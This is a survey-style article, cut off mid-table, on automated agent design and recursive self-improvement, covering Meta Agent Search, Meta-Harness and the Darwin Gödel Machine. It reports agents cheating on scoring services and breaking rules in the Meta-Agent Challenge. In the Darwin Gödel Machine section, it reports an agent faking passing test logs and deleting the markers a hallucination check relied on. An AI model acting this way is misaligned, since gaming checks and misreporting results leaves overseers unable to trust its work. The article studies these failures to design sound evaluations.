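# Recursive self-improvement of AI agent design: whether automated search can achieve it, and whether it amounts to AGI

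## Agents, search and the two questions

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a better version of itself, which then helps make the next one. The idea goes back to the 1960s and remained theoretical for decades. Experiments on it are now common because much of what determines how well a present-day AI agent works is ordinary program code, which language models have become good at writing. A researcher can have an agent rewrite another agent, or itself, then test whether the new version does better on some tasks.

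### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and returns text, and keeps nothing between calls, so a task with many steps requires a program around it. The program sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes (such as opening a file or running a test), puts the results into the next prompt, and repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The model and the program together are called an agent, and the program is called the harness, or scaffold. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, defines the harness as everything that determines how the model plans, calls tools, manages its context, stores files and checks results.

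A survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, puts this in symbols. An agent is a pair

A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and Σ for the scaffold: prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g, such as rules for what to do next. Either half can improve. Changing θ means more training, which is slow and costly. Changing Σ means editing text and code, which is quick and easy to undo. Most experiments on agents that design agents therefore freeze the model, meaning that θ stays as it is, and edit only the harness. Ren and colleagues also set aside whatever an agent picks up during one task and loses at the end of it, such as the conversation so far. Only a change that lasts into later tasks counts as self-improvement.

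An agent trying to speed up a program may make dozens of attempts, and its harness determines how much of that history the model sees. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a simple agent whose harness pasted every earlier attempt and its output into each new prompt, so the prompts grew as the work went on. Another agent rewrote the code over eight days, and a later version of the harness instead showed the model a compact summary of the starting solution and the recent attempts. This small change kept the prompts roughly the same length, and since long prompts cost more, a fixed budget could pay for more attempts.

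It is not obvious in advance whether such an edit will help. *Meta-Harness* (2026), a paper on automated harness search, warns that compressed feedback often leaves out the information needed to trace a late failure to an early decision. A summary might, for example, drop the one error message that mattered. The differences can also be large. The same paper cites a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark between harnesses around one fixed model. Reading the code will rarely show which version is better, so somebody has to run both and compare the results.

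### Agent design as a search problem

Running many versions and comparing them is a search problem with four parts: a space of candidates, a way to propose new ones, an evaluator that scores them, and a rule for choosing which to keep. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) frames agent design in nearly the same way, but treats proposing and keeping candidates as one "search algorithm".

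The candidates are agent harnesses that someone could write, and the experimenter chooses how wide to make the search space. A system that rewrites only the wording of prompts cannot find an agent with a different workflow. Hu and colleagues let a candidate be any Python program, and because Python can express any computation, their space contains every possible agent design. It therefore contains good designs, but also a great many useless ones, and we can't infer from this how long a search will take to find a good one.

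Today's systems differ from earlier ones mainly in using a language model to propose changes. Ren and colleagues recall that earlier self-modifying systems had to search through something close to machine code, or through the raw weights of a network, where almost any change does harm. A model that has learned from a great deal of human code, and can read the logs of failed runs, mostly proposes changes that at least make sense. Researchers often describe the set-up as an inner loop, in which an agent works on tasks, and an outer loop, which rewrites that agent.

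The evaluator runs the candidate on a set of tasks and usually takes the average. In the notation of Srikanth and colleagues, the grade of an agent a on T tasks is

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r(t, x)

where x is the solution that the agent hands in for task t, r(t, x) is the score of that solution, and the sum runs over all the tasks. The simplest selection rule keeps whichever agent has the highest g and edits that one next. Other rules keep an archive of many past agents, mediocre ones included, because a design that scores badly today may contain a part that pays off ten rewrites later.

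### What a score is worth

The evaluator is the weak point among the four parts. One reason is that a high score can be luck. Suppose an experimenter tests fifty equally good harnesses on 20 puzzles each, and every harness has an even chance of solving each puzzle. On average, the best of the fifty will solve about 15. Reporting that score would suggest a rise from 50% to 75% when nothing had improved, and on fresh puzzles the winner would fall back to about 10 out of 20. This overestimate grows as the search tries more candidates.

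The remedy is a held-out test, which uses tasks or data that played no part in choosing the candidate. In an experiment on visual puzzles, Hu and colleagues used 20 puzzles to guide the search and kept 60 others for the final measurement. Data hidden from the agents is not held out in this sense if it still influences the choice. In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, the agents never saw the private data used to grade them, but those grades decided which rewrites were kept. Grading on private data protects well against an agent that fits its solutions to the visible data, but not against the outer loop picking a candidate that scored well by luck. To guard against that, the researchers used four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run.

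An agent can also get a high score through reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, a benchmark for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip, may time a new kernel by itself on a fixed input. An agent can then produce a kernel that is very fast on that input but slows down or crashes in a real training run. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by inserting the kernels into real training loops and checking how much of the measured speed-up remained.

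The problem gets worse if an agent can reach the evaluator itself, because editing the test is often easier than passing it. Philipp Schmid, in the blog essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that agent and evaluator have to stay separate for now, because the score stops being evidence once the agent can change how scoring works. Weng also wants the evaluator and the permission controls outside the loop, and adds that these loops do best where a fast, precise score exists. A program's speed can be scored this way, but so far the originality of a research idea cannot. Any success of automated agent design is therefore initially a success on tasks that a machine can grade.

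Here, a search over agent designs is "tractable" if it repeatedly finds useful improvements within an acceptable budget and those improvements hold on held-out tests. This is looser than the technical sense in complexity theory, which concerns how running time grows with the size of a problem. The search doesn't have to find the best possible agent, but a single good rewrite isn't enough, since it may be a fluke. Srikanth and colleagues built their experiment around much the same demands. They looked for several successive gains in one run, gave every candidate the same budget so that no agent could win by spending more, and compared the results with a strong baseline, a production agent that people had developed over two years.

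"Bearable" has no sharp threshold, but a fair comparison is the effort people would need to get the same gain by hand. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) surveys an older kind of automated design search, which looks for neural network structures and has beaten the best human designs on many tasks. A small search space with many hand-picked choices is easy to search, while a large one takes longer but leaves more room for something new. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives figures for the compute used, which range from 27 GPU-days for one method to 22,400 for another, or about sixty years on a single GPU.

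### The Gödel machine, and why testing replaced proof

Luck and reward hacking are troubles of testing. One could avoid both by accepting a rewrite only with a mathematical proof that it helps, and there is a well-known design that does this. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts running side by side. One part acts in the world and collects reward. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now to the end of the machine's life:

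u = E[ r(now) + … + r(end) ]

The proof searcher works through candidate rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that switching to the rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The condition is demanding because leaving the code alone lets the search continue, so the value of that option includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. A rewrite passes only if it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proves on this basis that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial searcher. The machine's proof must also cover the rewrite's effect on all later self-changes, so if a rewrite sacrificed future ability to improve for a quick gain, the loss would be counted in u.

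Some useful proofs might be short. Schmidhuber mentions a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no resources to install. One can prove that this change is worthwhile without computing its exact utility. The benefit of a harness change is harder to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding tools to a coding agent. The effect of even seemingly useful tools, such as code search and a test runner, depends on the model's training and on the task, and a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms from which the behaviour of a large neural network follows, and nobody has them.

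Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by writing the probabilities into the axioms and proving theorems about expected reward. That is correct, but somebody has to know the probabilities to write those axioms. He also concedes that a real machine gains nothing from improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. For an agent built on a language model, that seems to exclude nearly every change an engineer would care about.

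So later systems kept the self-rewriting and gave up the proof. Zhang and colleagues test each new version on a benchmark of coding tasks, and compare the procedure to natural selection, which also tries out variations that no one has checked beforehand. Schmidhuber describes a method of this kind that is older than the Gödel machine, the success-story algorithm, which let a learning program modify itself and from time to time undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. Testing does not provide the guarantee that a proof would. A benchmark result measures how the current rewrite performs on the benchmark's tasks, but cannot guarantee how later rewrites that build on it will perform.

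### Better output, better agent, better improver

People use "self-improvement" for three different achievements. In the first, an agent whose job is to speed up a program edits it, reruns the tests and ends up with faster code. The output is better, but the agent that starts the next job is unchanged. In the second, the agent's harness changes so that it keeps a short summary of past attempts. If the change works, every later job runs through a better system. In the third, this changed agent rewrites agents, and its rewrites are better than those the old agent would have produced. The ability to improve has then itself improved, which is a second-order improvement. Schmid's essay makes nearly the same distinctions, using the terms iteration, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement.

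A better agent is not necessarily better at improving agents. Rising scores are not enough to show that it is, because an improver that never changes can also produce them if it keeps finding things to fix. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. Establishing it would require giving the old and new agents the same starting code and budget, letting each run the outer loop, and comparing the agents they produce on held-out tasks. This takes a lot of compute, since every data point requires a complete search.

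Rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues treat a coding agent's higher benchmark score as a sign that it is better at modifying itself. They call this a key assumption. It is reasonable, but fixing a bug in a known repository and deciding what an agent's design lacks are not obviously the same skill.

In the loose sense, RSI means that each improved system helps make the next, and the strict sense also requires each to be better at this than the one before. Schmid's essay adds a further condition, that the system should raise the standard of its own test without gaining the power to cheat on it. No public system meets that definition yet. The condition is useful because a fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. But an agent could become better at improving agents under a fixed test that it can't cheat on, and we can measure whether it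 has, so it seems best to treat getting better at improvement and raising the test's standard as separate requirements.

### Breadth of ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a very wide range of cognitive work. Definitions differ over how wide the range must be and which people the system must match, but all of them concern breadth of ability. RSI is a process, and a loop that rewrites harnesses could in principle run on an agent that is good at programming and little else. Writers have nevertheless long linked the two ideas. In 1965, I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people at every intellectual activity and design better machines, and in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that improves the machinery of its own intelligence. When OpenAI published material about RSI in 2026, the blogger Willison (2026) remarked,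 "I think it's their new AGI".

The first question is whether improving agents is a search problem that today's systems can solve, and whether the resulting agents get better at continuing the search. The second is whether such a loop, if it works, should be treated as the same thing as AGI.

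## Meta Agent Search: one agent designs another

Most early attempts to automate agent design changed only the prompts or rewired the connections between fixed parts. In 2024 Hu and colleagues proposed letting a language model write the whole agent, and made the first full case that agents can be designed by search. They call the designing model a meta agent and their algorithm Meta Agent Search.

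### Agents are code

Half of their case comes from the history of machine learning, where researchers have repeatedly built a component by hand and later replaced it with a learned one. In computer vision, engineers wrote rules for picking out edges and shapes in an image until neural networks that learned their own features did better. In 2024, people still designed agents by hand. They had invented chain-of-thought prompting (the model writes out its reasoning before it answers), debates between several copies of a model, and many other techniques, which they combined by trial and error.

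An agent's design is a program, so a search over Python code can in principle reach any design. Language models also handle code better than a notation invented for describing agents, and people can read the resulting designs.

A space that contains every design can still take very long to search, and the historical analogy gives little reason to expect otherwise. Learned vision features succeeded because training can compute how to change each parameter to reduce the error. A sceptical review on the blog emptysqua.re points out that code has no such gradient, so the meta agent can only guess which change might raise the score. Hu and colleagues ran only 25 to 30 proposals per search. So few guesses can succeed in such a large space only if the guesses are already good, which means the method depends heavily on what the model already knows about designing agents.

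The researchers also simplified the problem. A framework of under 100 lines of code handled model calls and prompt formatting, so the meta agent only had to write one function that takes a question and returns an answer. All the test tasks were single questions, unlike the long tasks involving files that present-day coding agents do.

### The algorithm step by step

1. The experimenter fills an archive with known hand-made designs, each with its code and its score.
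2. The meta agent reads the whole archive and proposes a new agent, first describing the idea in words and then writing the code. Its prompt asks for designs that are new and interesting as well as accurate.
3. The meta agent reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it checks whether the design really differs from those in the archive and whether the code matches the description. In the second it goes through a list of common coding mistakes.
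4. The new agent answers a set of validation questions and receives a score. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error and gets up to five attempts at a repair.
5. The new agent joins the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

GPT-4o designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. One search cost about $300 in model calls, or $500 for the visual puzzles, and most of that went to scoring the candidates.

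### Scores and transfer

Besides the puzzles, Hu and colleagues ran separate searches on four sets of questions. The table compares the resulting agents' test scores, out of 100, with those of the best of seven hand-made designs and an earlier method that optimises only the prompt.

| Question set | Best hand-made design | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
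| School maths in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains on reading and maths are large, but on the other two sets the margins of error, about three points either way, overlap with those of the hand-made designs. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, and rearranging the calls to the model cannot supply it. The maths result is the best support for searching over whole programs, since optimising only the prompt scored below the best hand-made design.

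Agents designed for one set of maths problems also worked on other sets. On GSM8K, another collection of school problems, the best of them scored 69.5, against 43.6 for the best hand-made design. One also scored 71.9 on the reading test, against 65.8, but none beat the hand-made designs on graduate science.

On the ARC visual puzzles, limited to grids of at most five by five, the best discovered agent solved 13.7% and the best hand-made one 8.0%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-3.5, with no further search, a discovered agent solved 48.3% and a hand-made one 39.3%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Hu and colleagues chose which agents to transfer by their scores on the test puzzles, so those puzzles were no longer a held-out test. The results also come from models far weaker than today's.

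The best puzzle-solving agent drafts five programs, collects comments from a simulated human critic and from "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity, revises each draft up to three times and combines the best three. ARC checks only whether the output grid is right, so emptysqua.re questions what an opinion on readability could contribute and suggests removing the experts one at a time. The published code gives another reason to doubt that the comments help. To avoid repetition, it splits them all into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model that revises the draft receives a jumble. The agent may well owe its score to its simpler parts, such as drafting several programs and keeping those that solve the worked examples. A total score does not show which parts of a winning design improved its performance, and later designs can inherit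 the useless ones.

### Whether the search builds on earlier designs

Hu and colleagues describe the archive as a supply of stepping stones. Three parts of the best puzzle agent's feedback mechanism first appeared separately, in rounds 5, 11 and 12. But this was only one run, and we can't tell from it how the search would have done without the archive.

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this by varying which earlier designs the meta agent was shown. One version showed it every earlier design, as in the original method. Another showed only the seven seed designs, so each proposal was independent of the others. A third showed the seven best designs so far. Each version ran three times on each of the four question sets.

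Averaged over the sets, the best seed design scored 49.0 on the test questions, the original method 52.2, the independent proposals 55.9, and the version with the seven best designs 55.2. Showing the meta agent its whole history, as the original method does, was therefore worse than showing it none. There were only three runs, and the maths scores varied by several points between them, so the order of the independent proposals and the seven-best version means little. The original method gained 3.2 points over the best seed design, much less than the average gain of nearly nine points in the table above.

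The original experiments hinted at this. The maths search reached 67.5 when it started from an empty archive, compared with 53.4 when it started with the seed designs, though the seeds helped on the other three sets. Hu and colleagues suggest that the seeds had narrowed the range of ideas.

So part of the apparent accumulation of discoveries is probably repeated sampling from a model that can already produce many agent designs. Sampling can still find a better agent, and it is easy to run in parallel. But the gains would probably flatten once the model has produced its best designs, which makes sampling a poor basis for a process that is supposed to build on its own results.

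### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues also asked when the gain is worth the money. A search has a fixed design cost C₀, and every question that the finished agent answers costs a little more. Suppose the designed agent costs c per question and gets a fraction a right, while the hand-made agent costs c′ and gets a fraction a′ right. On n questions the designed agent gives n·a correct answers for C₀ + n·c. The hand-made agent would charge n·a·c′/a′ for the same number of correct answers. The two bills are equal at

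n = C₀ / s, with s = a·c′/a′ − c

where s is the saving per task. If s is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. That was the usual outcome, because the designed agents cost more per question and their extra correct answers did not make up for it. Only on the reading and mixed-subject sets, and only with independent proposals, did the search break even, after about 15,000 questions.

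To gauge the size of s, suppose the design cost is the $300 that Hu and colleagues paid for a search. At a saving of two cents per question, the search breaks even after 300 / 0.02 = 15,000 questions, and at a fifth of a cent, after 150,000. Cheaper model calls alone would not change these break-even points, because they would reduce the design cost and the saving in the same proportion.

The calculation treats hand-made designs as free. This is fair for chain-of-thought, which anyone can copy from a paper, but not for a harness that an engineer must spend several weeks building for a company's own tasks. The $300 is very little compared with several weeks' salary, so the search would pay for itself much sooner.

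### Reading the traces

Earlier designs and their scores may help so little because a score carries almost no information about what went wrong. Hu and colleagues had suggested that a future meta agent should study the logs of its candidates' runs, and the system in *Meta-Harness* does this. For every candidate, it stores a folder with the source code, the scores and the raw execution traces (prompts, tool calls and model replies). The proposer, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6), searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools, chooses which earlier attempts to look at and writes new harnesses, which a separate program scores. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. On command-line tasks, the most demanding setting, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, about two-fifths of them traces.

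One experiment measured what the traces contribute when the task is to sort texts into categories, such as the criminal charge that fits a case description. When the proposer saw only code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy on the data used for the search. Adding summaries written by a model gave 34.9%, and access to the raw traces gave 50.0%. With an equal number of evaluations, the best candidates from three older search methods scored between 40.2% and 45.6%. The best of a batch of independent proposals scored 44.2%, and the best from the full system scored 56.7%. Without detailed feedback, an elaborate search did hardly better than asking a model many times and keeping the best answer, which agrees well with what El and colleagues found.

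On held-out test data, the selected harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed competitor. Most of the gain came from the criminal charges dataset, where it scored 45% against 29%. It was slightly behind on a chemistry dataset. On nine other datasets not used in the search, its lead was smaller, at 73.1% against 70.2%. For olympiad maths, the search produced a routine that looks up similar solved problems. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of them new to the harness, but a standard keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points. The search improved results at a bearable cost, and the gains held on new data, though most were modest.

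The result on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, is weaker evidence. The discovered harness solved 76.4% of them with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that the search started from, solved 74.7%, and the top entry on the public leaderboard solved 81.8%. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final score, and the lead over Terminus-KIRA is one or two tasks. *Meta-Harness* defends reusing the tasks on the grounds that people who build harnesses by hand also tune them on this benchmark, and that the benchmark is too small to split into separate search and test sets.

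The first six attempts in this search all scored below the starting harness. After two of them, the proposer worked out that both had told the agent in its prompt to clean up, and that the agent had then deleted things it still needed. It tested the other changes alone, and the score fell much less. In the seventh round, it left the existing logic untouched and added a command that runs before work begins. The command lists the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine, and the list goes into the first prompt. This saves the agent two to four turns of looking around. An engineer might have arrived at this unremarkable edit in much the same way.

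*Meta-Harness* tested only one proposer, and suggests that the method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. Later papers varied the proposer. *HERO* (2026) ran the loop with GPT-5 as the proposer, as a baseline for a different method. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) used no outside proposer. It trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to edit its own harness as well as solve the tasks, and this model did about as well on the text-sorting problem.

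### Building an agent from scratch

These searches gave the designer a lot of help, including seed designs and a fixed loop that kept the records. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that help. A coding agent gets a sandbox, practice tasks, a service that scores its attempts on them, and 12 or 24 hours to write an agent that does well on hidden test tasks. The five domains are competition maths, graduate science, competitive programming, fixing bugs in real code repositories and command-line work. Within a domain, all the coding agents build around the same fairly small model, so a better score has to come from a better design.

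Only 5 of the 39 combinations of builder and domain beat the human baseline on average over three runs, two of them by about a point or less. In the first three domains, the baseline was undemanding, a minimal agent with standard prompts. The clearest success was Claude Opus 4.7 on command-line work, where the agent it built scored 39.3%, compared with 32.6% for a well-known hand-built harness.

The same builder's results could vary widely. Opus 4.6 wrote three bug-fixing agents, which scored 60%, 51% and 22%. A few other agents scored zero because they ran out of time before saving the answers they had. Builders that spent longer between tests tended to do better, while the number of tests hardly mattered. The best agents were simple. For reasoning tasks, they generated several answers in parallel and chose the most common one, and for the other tasks they ran a plain loop with a few tools.

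This looks much worse than the results in *Meta-Harness*, but the starting points differ. A search that begins with a strong harness, and can keep it when nothing scores better, is unlikely to end far below it. The builders in the challenge began with little more than an interface to fill in. Results also depend on the model. The average score rose from 44% with Opus 4.6 to 61% with Opus 4.7 on bug fixing, and from 26% to 39% on command-line work, so the count of 5 in 39, from models of early 2026, may already be out of date.

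An auditing agent read the code and logs of every run and flagged five in which the builder had tried to cheat. None of these attempts raised the test score, because the hidden tasks were in a separate container that the builders could not open. While developing the benchmark, Lu and colleagues also saw one agent exploit the scoring service to get the answers to all 591 practice science questions. In another trial, they told agents to get a high score by building on a model but gave them no working access to it, and seven of the eight runs broke the rules. Yet frontier models nearly always refused when the researchers directly told them to exploit the benchmark.

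Apart from the small model that trains itself, the designer in all these experiments stays the same throughout. GPT-4o is no better at designing agents in the thirtieth round than in the first, except for what it picks up from the archive. The experiments provide evidence on whether searching for agent designs is tractable, but they do not test whether a newly designed agent would be a better designer. Hu and colleagues left that for future work, noting that the meta agent is itself an agent, so the same search could improve it too. The most direct way to try this is to have a coding agent edit its own code.

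## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent that edits its own source code is both the designer and the program being designed, so a better file-editing tool helps it fix bugs in other people's code and make its next edit to itself. But an edit that breaks this tool leaves the agent unable to solve tasks or repair the damage, so the experimenter has to keep earlier versions that still work.

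### Two earlier systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with a very short program, which they call an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself code, it can work on itself, as long as there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver I by the quality of the solutions it produces on a set D of tasks:

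û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Here s is the starting solution to a task, u scores solutions and L is the language model. In each round the current improver rewrites its own code to raise û. The main test was a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. With GPT-4, average results on new instances of the puzzle rose over the rounds, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they fell. One of the better improvers also beat the original on five other problems. It scored 75% against 21% on a logic problem, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on a scheduling-like assignment problem. The score û measures the ability to improve solutions more directly than a coding benchmark does, though only on small algorithmic problems. Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that does better on tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

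*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a coding agent that can edit its entire codebase. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the records of earlier agents, chooses an improvement and implements it. Agents are ranked by benchmark score (half the weight), low cost and speed (a quarter each). One of the benchmarks was SWE-benchVerified, which uses real issues from open-source Python projects and checks the agent's fixes with hidden tests. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 of these tasks rose from 17% to 51%. Progress was uneven, with 27% in round 13 and a peak of 53% in round 14. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote itself a tool that changed just the relevant lines. A separate run on competition maths and graduate science brought little gain. The agent often just passed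 the question to a reasoning model that was already good at such problems, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps disrupted that model's own reasoning.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps every working agent in an archive, and any of them can become the parent of a new agent, not just the best so far. The archive starts with a single simple agent that has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

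1. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like an issue on GitHub.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the proposal in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
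4. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score.

The exact rule for choosing a parent gives each agent a weight w:

w = s · h, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. The probability of picking an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Consider an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and already has four children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

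Testing is the expensive part, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Zhang and colleagues therefore test in stages. They first test every child agent on ten tasks to check that it can edit code at all, and those that pass get 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.

The agents cannot change the archive rules or the choice of parent. The instructions to o1 are also fixed, though a later system, Hyperagents, removed this last restriction. On SWE-bench, o1's input includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could in principle leak the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

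### Scores and ablations

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, where the agents were tested using OpenAI's o3-mini. The starting agent scored 14% on a 50-task sample and the best agent 38%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. Picking the winner by its score on a sample tends to inflate that score, which would explain why only the best agent did clearly worse on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result has no comparable score on a larger set, so 50% is probably somewhat too high.

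The agents made ordinary engineering changes to themselves. They learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily on the way to the final SWE-bench agent, whose line of descent includes two agents that scored below their parents.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the best score in per cent, with Polyglot measured on the 50-task sample.

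| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edit the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive: always edit the newest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit hampers all later work. The most relevant comparison for recursive self-improvement is the version in which the starting agent makes every edit. This version keeps the archive, the choice of parent and o1's proposals, but an agent's better tools no longer help with later edits. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require recursive self-improvement, and letting the improved agents do the editing added the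 remaining ten or eleven points.

Those points are probably not just luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although the paper reports no repeat runs for the reduced versions. But the versions had the same number of iterations, not the same budget. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. The full system probably cost more partly because more of its children worked (51% against 33%) and went on to further tests, and because stronger agents tend to cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues reply that the cheaper versions had stopped improving, so more money might not have helped them, but they did not test this.

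### Transfer to other models and languages

The best SWE-bench agent kept its advantage over the starting agent when run with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its search, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The Polyglot result is better evidence against leaked answers than reading the logs, because SWE-bench's hidden tests would not help an agent solve Polyglot tasks.

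Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot itself, its lead over the starting agent shrank to 1.3 points (33.3% against 32.0%) when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, and to 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but most of the Polyglot gain seems to have come from fixing problems that o3-mini, unlike the Claude models, had with the original harness. Transfer between programming languages worked better. When the search used only Python tasks, the resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as one whose search had included them.

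### An agent that defeated the check

When its prompt grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it wrote a log showing that all the unit tests had passed, though none had run. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, explains in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a log stays in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeds as if its code had passed the tests.

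Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to see if the system could fix this fault. They had the harness write special markers into the log at every real tool call, so any markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 1 point for avoiding imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every model call. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Changes along its line of descent had improved the logging of tool calls and tried ways to handle invented ones, such as deleting them from the text.

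Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, which the instructions had forbidden. The model could still invent tool results, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the check could not detect invented results. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents because agents that could see it defeated it more often. Hiding it was not enough because the check relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. Keeping an evaluator separate therefore means protecting the data it reads as well as its code. People could spot the trick because the archive preserves every edit and this one was short enough to read.

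### Does better coding mean better self-improvement?

The version with a fixed editor somewhat supports the assumption that better coders are better at improving themselves, because later agents did more with o1's proposals than the starting agent could.

The agents improved at something narrower than "self-improvement" suggests. In both versions o1 decided what to change, so the comparison only tests how well an agent carries out a given change. The starting agent also had to rewrite a whole file to alter one line, which gets harder as the code grows. Once an agent can replace a single piece of text, it cannot get the same gain again. The extra ten points may therefore come from one or two early repairs to the editing tool, in which case they are not evidence that each generation improves faster than the last.

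A coding score can also mislead the search about which agents to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants become. After each search had finished, they compared every agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect predictor, was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Some of this weakness is noise from testing agents on few tasks, but the correlation should still be fairly strong because children inherit most of their parent's code.

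### Scoring a family of agents

Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ]

where U(a′) is the true score of agent a′, the maximum runs over everyone in a's clade when the search ends, and E averages over the ways the search might go. An agent has a high CMP if building on it is likely to lead to a very good agent eventually, even if its own score is mediocre.

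Nobody can compute this during a search, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate it from the tests run so far. They add up all the tasks that the clade has solved (S) and failed (F):

estimated CMP = S / (S + F)

Suppose a starting agent has two children, A and B, each with two children of its own, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Own score | Solved by its clade | Estimated CMP |
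|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 | 70% | 27 of 60 | 45% |
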